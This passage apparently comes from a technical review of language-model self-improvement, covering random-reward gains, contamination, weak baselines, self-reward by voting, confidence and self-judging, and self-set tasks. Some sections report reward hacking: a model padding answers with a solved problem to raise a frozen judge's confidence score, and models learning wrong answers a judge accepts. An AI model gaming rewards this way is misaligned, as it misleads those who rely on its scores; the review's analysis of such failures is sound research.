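Much of the difference between model families comes from how Qwen2.5-Math already solved problems before the experiment. In 65% of its MATH-500 answers, it wrote Python code, which it could not run, and then predicted the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the additional code answers had been as accurate as the original ones, this change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half the gain.

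Shao and colleagues then got a similar effect without training. They forced the untrained model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code use doesn't explain all of the gains. When the researchers rewarded only attempts that contained no Python, the reward for boxed answers no longer improved scores, but the reward for wrong answers still did on MATH-500. Unlike these rewards, rewarding correct answers first made code more common and then less common, as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. Two runs with similar final scores can therefore have changed the model in different ways.

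### How a random score could push in one direction

Under random rewards, right and wrong attempts both have an average advantage of zero. This holds even when most attempts are right, because most of the penalized attempts are then right too. Any consistent direction in the updates must therefore come from something other than the rewards.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much change in a token's probability counts in an update. The limit applies to the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and the usual range is 0.8 to 1.2. Inside this range, random rewards and penalties cancel on average. Outside it, only feedback that moves the ratio back toward the range has an effect, so penalties still lower a ratio above 1.2 and rewards still raise one below 0.8.

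*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this favours the model's existing behaviour. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible. The update can therefore push its probability back up after a fall but never back down after a rise. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6, so the update pushes it back from either side. Over many steps, tokens that were already highly probable become more so.

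When Shao and colleagues removed clipping by three methods, neither accuracy nor the use of code rose reliably, though some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of their paper, but present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, followed the same settings and found nearly the reverse. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the researchers calculated that its contribution is at most about a seventeenth the size of the rest of the update. This calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the update points in random directions and largely cancels over hundreds of steps, whereas a small bias accumulates. The improvement in unclipped runs is harder to reconcile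 with the clipping account.

Chen and colleagues think the model's strength on the task matters more. An 8-billion-parameter Llama that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. The training then became unstable and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. The researchers suggest this is because a strong model produces fewer wrong attempts for random rewards to reinforce by chance.

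Chen and colleagues' formula can explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they improve it. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, correct scoring gives the right attempts a combined advantage of 12 × 4/16 = 3, before division by the standard deviation. According to the formula, random scoring loses all of this advantage on average, however many attempts are right.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that RLOO and REBEL left performance flat, while GRPO and PPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO still drifted toward the options that were more likely at the start. This suggests some bias in the update itself, but doesn't show how much of Qwen's gain the bias explains. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, describes the question as open,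 partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### The same training on two versions of a model

If random rewards work by strengthening something already in the model, models that start out different should respond differently to the same training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two saved versions of Olmo 2 7B. The earlier version came from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens, about 0.13% more, from the start of mid-training, when developers train the model on selected, task-focused text.

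Each version wrote a set of attempts at newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the attempts and trained both versions on each set, with 16 runs per combination and 500 updates per run.

| Attempts written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
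| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The two models trained on the same attempts from the later version, with the same rewards, but one gained 13.7 points and the other 2.9. The number of wrong attempts rewarded by luck was the same for both, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

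The comparison on the earlier version's attempts is less convincing. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, but 4.2 of those points came from the best run, which rose by 66.5. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

When the models trained on their own fresh attempts, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the earlier version gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. The later version gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. This gain didn't last through mid-training, and only three of the twelve versions saved during that stage gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards. The average changes ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the later version's gain of 26.8.

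Mao and colleagues also replaced every training question with random tokens, using a version from 50 billion tokens into mid-training that started at 20.5% accuracy. In one condition, the prompt kept its instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The best of 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5% on real problems, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every recorded test. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

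A model can thus become much better at arithmetic problems without seeing one during training or being told which answers are right. It may have learned only to produce the kind of answer that the instruction asks for, and Mao and colleagues allow that the mechanism could be this superficial. The 68.5% figure comes from the best of 32 runs, which can be identified only with the answers to the test problems, so somebody without those answers could expect only an average result.

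Ai2's researchers chose the mid-training text, and a tiny amount of it changed how the model responded to later training. Some of what looks like self-improvement may therefore be a delayed effect of data that the model's designers selected.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model that saw the test problems during pretraining may need only a small change in behavior to recall the answers. Wu and colleagues tested for such contamination by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none exactly and answered 2.0% correctly.

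When given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest exactly for 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Random rewards also helped it much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions. The accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers, since exact answers often had many decimal places. With this reward, performance on 300 other expressions rose steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced little or no improvement, and a reward that favoured wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

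Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, causes the gains from random rewards. Their evidence suggests that contamination probably contributed to the MATH-500 result, but evaluating long expressions differs from solving competition problems in ways besides novelty. A habit such as writing Python might help with only one of them. Mao and colleagues also got large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, which no model could have memorized.

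### Format, length limits and understated baselines

A grading program marks a correct answer wrong if it can't find the answer in the response, so formatting alone can change a model's score. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for boxing its answers, whether or not they were correct, raised its score by 13.8 points, although some of that gain came from the model using Python more often. Formatting matters much less in other tasks, as Nagar and Tan found with tic-tac-toe.

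Length limits can similarly hide a model's ability. In the token-swapping experiment, the base model left 12.2% of its AIME answers unfinished, so training that only taught it to finish within the limit could have raised its score by up to 12.2 points. The actual gain would probably be much smaller, because hard problems tend to account for the unfinished answers.

Such effects become misleading when researchers measure the untrained model under worse conditions than necessary. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported starting score was well below the score for the same model in official releases or standardized tests. They list the answer format, the program that reads the answers, the randomness of sampling and the maximum length among the likely causes of the low starting scores.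 In several cases, the trained model did worse than the properly measured untrained one.

But they compared published scores and did not retest every model under the same conditions, so better conditions might have raised the trained models' scores too. *Spurious Rewards* offers a cleaner example. When the baseline is the untrained model's 64.4% with the Python opening, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.4, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.1. The difference between the two gains is 7.7 points with either baseline.

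### Luck in training and testing

Each training run depends on a seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. Sometimes the seed has little effect on the results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models.

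The random seed can also matter more than the method under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The runs differed only in the seed, and they scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the line that the scoring program reads, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. None of the changes to data or method tested in the paper had as large an effect as the seed.

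Small tests add another kind of luck. AIME has 30 problems a year. If a model solves 20% of them with one attempt each, the standard error, which measures how far such a score typically falls from the model's true accuracy on similar problems, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 points. A score of 20% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 6% to 34%. If two models near this level took separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, and they would have to differ by about 20 points, or six problems, before luck became an unlikely explanation.

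Testing both models on the same problems reduces the error in comparing them, because neither gets an easier set. Averaging over many attempts per problem also helps, but 30 problems still can't represent all of mathematics. On MATH-500, the standard error at 50% accuracy is only 2.2 points, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The 10.2-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to about three of its 30 problems.

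### Controls for a claim of self-improvement

Researchers who report that a small model improved itself should provide the following:

- A run with random rewards and another with rewards for format alone, both with the same settings as the main run. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines. They put other results in proportion: rewarding the model's own most common answer gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than tossing a coin.
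- Results from several model families, preferably including one with public pretraining data.
- Test problems that are newer than the base model's training data, or that a program generates afresh.
- The untrained model's best score after the same effort on prompts, worked examples and sampling settings, with the same answer-reading program and length limit as the trained model. Unfinished and unreadable answers should have their own count.
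- The base model's pass@k on the task. According to a 2025 paper, *Mirage or Method?*, this is a key factor in whether surprising results such as gains from spurious rewards appear.
- Several complete training runs, with the average and every individual result. Researchers should choose the version to report on problems that are not in the final test.
- A standard error for the difference between the trained and untrained models, on a test large enough to detect the gain they claim.
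- For every decision credited to the model, such as which problem to practise next, a run in which a random choice replaces it.

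## Rewards the model gives itself

With self-reward, the training program computes the score from the model's own output, without an answer key or tests. It can count how often the model's attempts agree, use the probabilities the model gave its tokens, or prompt the model to mark an answer as correct or incorrect. None of these methods adds outside information about the right answer, so any gain must come from something the model could already do on some attempts, or from side effects of training that appear even with random rewards.

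### Majority vote

The simplest self-reward keeps the GRPO loop but replaces the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each problem 64 times. They used the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct. They then trained on 32 of the attempts, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The problems came from the same benchmark they later used to test the model, so it practised on the test questions without seeing the answers.

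Voting helps when the right answer is already in the lead. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability p, independently each time. The majority of five votes is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

If p is 60%, the three terms are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the vote is right 68% of the time. If p is 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time. With 65 votes, the figures are about 95% and 5%. Voting raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right but lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. If p is 60% for half the questions on a test and 40% for the other half, average accuracy stays at 50% however many votes there are. Suppose training continued until the model always gave its most common answer, and practice on one question had no effect on the others. Its final accuracy would then be the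 share of questions on which the right answer was the most common at the start.

When the answer can be any number, the correct one wins the vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong one. If a model is right 20% of the time, the correct answer still wins if the wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, but it loses if 30% of the attempts give the same wrong answer.

Zuo and colleagues applied the method separately to each benchmark, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

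| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved almost as fast as a copy that trained on the true answers to the same questions.

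Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level. If the difficulty of the mathematics had been limiting its scores, it should have done better on the easiest level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, against a limit of 3,072, and 624 tokens afterwards. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 65.0% for the same untrained model on MATH problems. If the two tests are comparable, voting added about 8 points to what the model could already do, not 40. The 15-point gain for Llama is harder to explain this way, because Llama models mostly failed to improve when Shao and colleagues gave them random rewards.

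In its first votes on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong attempt correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the voted answer, even if the voted answer is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and see it as a main reason why the method works on hard problems.

But the share of correct rewards is a poor guide to what the model learns. For example, a model might attempt a problem 20 times, with two attempts agreeing on a wrong answer, one giving the right answer, and the other 17 each giving a different wrong answer. The answer given twice wins the vote, so those two attempts are rewarded and the right one isn't, but the other 17 rewards (85%) are correct. GRPO then gives the two rewarded attempts an advantage of +3.0 and the other 18 an advantage of −0.33, so the update directly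 makes two wrong attempts more likely and the right one less likely.

A simpler explanation for the AIME result is that the model may mostly have learned to give in one attempt the answer that used to take a vote. After training, it scored 40.2% with single attempts, about one more problem out of 30 than voting had got right before training. This doesn't explain the result on AMC, another American competition, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher after training than its own votes had before. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the votes improving as the model does. Shorter, properly finished answers could also have contributed.

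Majority voting also ignores how close the vote was, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. An answer that wins with 17% of the votes becomes the same kind of label as one that wins with 95%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) addresses this by accepting a label only when agreement is strong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets a software tool overrule a popular wrong answer, which reintroduces an outside check.

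### Confidence and entropy

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did without them. Their method, Intuitor, rewards what they call self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely. For an attempt of n tokens and a vocabulary V,

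$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

where p_i(j) is the probability of token j at position i. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, a 50–50 split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51, and a 99–1 split 1.61. It makes no difference to the score whether the favoured token is the right one.

Related methods reward low entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are. Some compute entropy over tokens, while EMPO, another 2025 method, computes it over whole answers grouped by meaning. This makes EMPO a version of the vote with graded rather than all-or-nothing rewards.

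Confidence scores almost never tie, which changes how GRPO handles hard problems. When eight attempts all fail under RLVR, their rewards tie and the model learns nothing from them. Under Intuitor, some of the failed attempts still score higher than others, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which puts tiny differences in confidence on the same scale as large ones. The update then makes the failures with the highest confidence scores more likely.

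Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with seven attempts at each, using the same settings for every reward. They tested it on mathematics and on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which asks for working programs, and CRUXEval, which asks what a given program will output:

| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
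| True answers | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor does slightly worse overall than training on true answers, according to the paper's discussion of the results. This is more accurate than the abstract, which says the two match in mathematics. Intuitor's programming results are surprising because the training data contained no programming.

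Learning to respond properly accounts for at least part of this. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote repetitive nonsense in reply to chat-style prompts and solved 0.2% of grade-school math problems. After Intuitor training it solved 71.1%, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from its own confidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems and followed its answers to ten test questions, it first stopped writing invalid code and only later began to reason before coding. A model tends to be less sure of its next token in a rambling or malformed answer, so confidence may be a good signal of coherence but a weaker one of correctness.

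Random rewards and a plain entropy reward both made training collapse in this setup, while Intuitor stayed stable, so its gains would not have come from just any reward. However, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether gains from average self-certainty last as training continues.

It also matters which version of the model computes the confidence. In one run, Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model score the attempts. After about 100 updates, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. The frozen copy gave this easy extra text very high confidence, so the score rose while answers grew longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model scored its own attempts with its current weights.

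Comparisons with training on true answers can also make self-reward look better than it is. Yu and colleagues report that EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five mathematics tests from 32.6% to 38.5%, while GRPO with true answers raised it to 35.7%. Nearly all of the 2.8-point difference comes from two small tests, on which the EMPO model solved a total of five more problems than the GRPO model.

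### Asking the model to judge

In the remaining kind of self-reward, the model judges an answer. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with FLAN-T5-Large, which has 780 million parameters, in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*. They gave a frozen copy of the model each question and answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used its yes or no as the reward. They froze the copy to keep training stable, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who used a different signal and different models, had success when the model that supplied the reward kept changing during training.

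Self-judging raised average accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%. Training on the true answers raised it to 43.9%, a little over twice the gain. A vote among 40 attempts by the untrained model reached 35.5%. The gap between the two training methods was largest on a task that asks whether a person in a chain of liars and truth-tellers is telling the truth. Self-judging raised accuracy there from 43.6% to 52.9%, barely better than guessing between yes and no, and training on the true answers raised it to 72.2%.

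Pang and colleagues argue that the method works because evaluating text is easier than writing it, even for small models. Their evidence comes from a task in which the model writes a sentence using several given words. FLAN-T5-Large wrote an acceptable sentence 27% of the time and judged its sentences correctly 42% of the time. But these percentages aren't comparable, because always answering "no" would have judged about 73% of the sentences correctly, and tossing a coin about half.

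### The generation-verification gap

A judge is useful for training if the answers it accepts are better than the answers it was given. This improvement is the generation-verification gap, which Yuda Song and colleagues measured across many models in *Mind the Gap* (2024). For answers that are simply right or wrong, and a judge that simply accepts or rejects them,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} - p$$

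where p is the share of the model's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The fraction is the accuracy of the accepted answers.

The gap is positive whenever a is greater than b. It is zero for a judge that accepts everything or decides by coin toss. Whether FLAN-T5-Large's gap was positive or negative can't be determined from its 42% accuracy, because a judge that favours right sentences and one that favours wrong sentences can both score 42%.

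In practice, the gap can be negative, meaning that filtering by the model's own judgement makes its answers worse. Song and colleagues compared seven verification methods on grade-school mathematics. All seven improved the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, but four worsened those of the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the same term for a slightly different quantity, a model's success at verifying facts minus its success at producing them. They taught invented facts to eight open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. That supports the idea that a model can usefully judge what it can't yet reliably write. But after the models learned a changed version of a fact, they produced the new answer and still accepted the old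 one, so a model used as a judge in this state would reward two contradictory answers.

### The sharpening theorem

Even a judge that ranks answers perfectly can only reward answers the model produces. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), in which Audrey Huang and colleagues formalized sharpening, shows how much this limits training. For each prompt x, let y\*(x) be the answer with the highest self-reward, which in the simplest version is the base model's most probable answer. The training algorithm can sample answers from the base model and look up their probabilities. It succeeds if the trained model gives y\*(x) more than half the time on all but a small share of prompts.

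The cost depends on a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where π is the base model's probability for the answer and the average runs over prompts. For a single prompt, 1/π is the average number of attempts before y\* first appears, which is 100 for an answer with a probability of 1% and a million for one with a probability of one in a million. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples that any such algorithm needs grows at least as fast as some power of C. Good answers must therefore already have enough probability, or self-training becomes too expensive to work.

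The requirement is weaker when many different answers are acceptable, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary language models often have good coverage. The theorem does not establish whether y\* is correct, so an algorithm can sharpen a model perfectly and still make it less accurate.

### A closed loop on logic puzzles

The most careful comparison of self-judging with true answers is *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (June 2026), by Qi, Baby and colleagues, most of them at Google. They gave a model only a set of questions, with no answers, tools or help from another model, a setting they call a closed loop.

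The main questions were Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false, and knights never lie. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder because they allow more combinations of knights and knaves, with 256 for eight people.

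One round of training went as follows:

1. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. Under a different prompt, the same model judged each solution 16 times as correct or incorrect.
3. A program labelled a solution good if at least 60% of the judgements called it correct and bad if at least 60% called it incorrect. With 16 judgements, that takes ten votes. The program discarded solutions with seven to nine votes either way.
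4. The program paired good and bad solutions to the same puzzle, and the researchers trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes the preferred solution more likely relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its starting point.

Unlike GRPO, this trains on pairs prepared in advance. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same procedure with oracle supervision, in which the true solutions replaced the model's judgements. Most runs trained only on puzzles with two or three people. The curriculum runs added a round on puzzles with four or five. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

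| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own judgements, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own judgements, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own judgements, curriculum | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True answers, curriculum | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

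Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points between training with self-judging and training with true answers, but the upper figure comes from comparing one round of self-judging with two rounds of true answers. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap is 5.9 points for one round and 8.5 for the curriculum. In both cases, self-judging produced 62% of the gain from true answers.

This share is slightly inflated because the 44.8% is the best of four results from different voting thresholds in the second round. The others ranged from 40.1% to 43.7%. Training with true answers has no such threshold to tune, and choosing the best threshold by test score requires true answers. The result also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own judgements and to 30.6% with true answers, so its own judgements produced only about a sixth of the gain from true answers.

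Some runs mixed the two kinds of supervision. When Gemma trained on its own judgements of the easy puzzles and then on true answers to the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers throughout. When it trained on true answers to the easy puzzles and then on its own judgements of the harder ones, it reached 48.0% at best. So Gemma needed true answers only for the harder puzzles.

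Unfortunately, answers to hard problems usually cost the most to obtain. Yu and colleagues designed EasyRL for training on 2,000 easy problems with answers and 18,000 harder ones without. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on the five mathematics tests to 40.3%, compared with 38.5% for EMPO, which uses no answers. The 1.8-point advantage from using answers is modest, as expected from the Gemma results.

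Gemma got better at judging solutions as well as producing them. Qi and colleagues tested its judgement on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. Before training, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. If 62% of solutions are right, as on the easy puzzles, the formula for the gap implies that 67% of the solutions it accepts would be right before training and 85% after one round.

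The three rounds of self-judging added less each time (9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points), even though the model seemed to be getting better at improving itself. Every round reused the same puzzles, so the model may have had little left to learn from them, however good the judge was.

The sharpening account predicts this slowdown. Over the three rounds, the model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts went from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve, but learned to solve hardly any new ones.

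Qi and colleagues also had the judge give its reasons for rejecting a solution, and had the model revise the solution up to four times. They then paired the rejected solution with the revision the judge accepted. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 42.2% in one round, slightly higher than with judging alone. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers, while the 1-billion-parameter version did not improve. Revision takes more computing and introduces errors. In 100 examples from the 4-billion-parameter model, one revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 right ones wrong.

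### Weaker results on ordinary problems

The puzzles suit this kind of training unusually well. Qi and colleagues also trained models on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning questions that includes proofs and open-ended science problems, and tested them on standard mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH level | TabMWP (problems with tables) |
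| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.2% → 89.0% | 75.8% → 77.4% | 53.7% → 55.1% | 84.5% → 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% → 90.6% | 73.5% → 76.0% | 49.7% → 51.5% | 91.9% → 92.3% |

Doubling the training data to 40,000 examples brought little further improvement and lowered Gemma's scores on TabMWP and on the puzzles. There is no oracle run for comparison, because many of the training questions have no answer that a program can check.

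Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended questions. That may be true of the OpenThoughts3 questions, on which nobody measured the judge's accuracy, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a separate check on 60 questions from each source, Gemma's verdicts were right 81% to 89% of the time on MATH problems and only 53% to 60% of the time on the puzzles, yet the MATH problems yielded the smaller gain.

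The room for sharpening explains more of the difference between the puzzles and MATH-500. Gemma solved 31% of the puzzles with one attempt and 78% with 32 attempts, so it could gain 47 points from reliability alone. On MATH-500, it solved 75.8% with one attempt and 93.8% with 32, which left 18 points to gain. Three rounds of self-judging achieved 28% of the possible gain on the puzzles and 14% on MATH-500, so the smaller room on MATH-500 explains only part of the difference.

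### False improvements

Errors in a judge do more harm in training than in a one-off test, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge rewards. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge shown a finished answer scores its plausibility, and that the model in training learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. To detect this, Zhou used an exact-match check against known answers hidden from the judge. Without such a check, the rising score looks like progress. Voting is less exposed to this problem because each vote is a fresh attempt at the question, so persuasive wording in one attempt can't influence the others.

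*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) lists eleven ways the scoring failed during months of running self-improvement loops on contracts, legal compliance and code quality. The loops edited prompts, the instructions given to a model, rather than the model's weights, so they show how a judge can fail but not how those failures would have affected reinforcement learning. Rewriting the judge's instructions soon stopped helping, and Wahi's solution is to let fixed checks overrule the judge. But fixed programs can fail too. In one case, a prompt with broken syntax won because the program that read the results silently fell back on a default, which raised the score.

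### Tasks without a verifier

There is little reason to prefer self-reward when a reliable program or answer key can check the model's work. It is most useful for tasks that have neither, such as writing a story or a summary, where there is no single right answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) points out that even in programming, tests are often missing or unreliable for changes to a large codebase.

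*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tasks of this kind. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and compared each pair of responses four times. Each response's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The model's judgements were also rewarded when they agreed with the overall ranking, so that training covered judging as well as writing.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers to general questions with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9% within a few dozen training steps. Earlier self-rewarding methods that Ou and colleagues ran on the same model reached 51.3% to 54.7%. In story writing, the method was no better than the strongest of these, winning 50.5% of comparisons.

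For summaries, they also trained a version with GRPO, using ROUGE-L as the verifier. ROUGE-L is a fixed program that measures how much of the wording a summary shares with one written by a person. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the outside judge, preferred the self-judged model's summaries to the GRPO model's 99% of the time. The GRPO model's summaries were about a fifth as long, and the difference in length may have influenced GPT-4o's choices. Still, a model's own judgments can be a better training reward than a precise measure of the wrong thing.

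Language models tend to prefer longer responses and to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Ou and colleagues had to correct for both biases in advance. They swapped the order in half of the comparisons, counted only pairs of similar length, and gave shorter winners a larger reward. They could do this because other researchers had already discovered these biases by checking model judges from outside. The reward for consistent judgements wouldn't have exposed them, since a judge that always preferred the more flattering response would be consistent. Because GPT-4o and the AlpacaEval judge are also language models, the results would count any preference they share with Qwen3-8B as an improvement.

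## Training tasks the model sets itself

Self-reward removes the need for an answer key, but people still supply the questions, and a fixed set teaches the model less as it masters them. A model that writes its own questions could make them harder as it improves. It then needs a way to determine the right answers and new material to draw on, or it will keep writing the same few kinds of question.

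### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python as the source of right answers. Their exercises consist of a short program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1, with the input 3 and the output 10. It yields three types of exercise:

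- **Deduction:** the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the model sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Both 3 and −3 count as right, since the program returns 10 for either.
- **Induction:** the model sees a few pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. Python also tests this program on pairs that the model hasn't seen.

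One model acts as both proposer and solver. Each training step goes as follows:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few earlier exercises and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different. For induction, it gets an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The training software rejects it if it crashes, uses a package from a list of unsafe ones, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the exercise joins the stock, with the output that Python computed.
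3. As solver, the same model attempts the exercises, and Python checks its answers.
4. The software rewards both roles and updates the model. It compares each reward with others for the same role and exercise type, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

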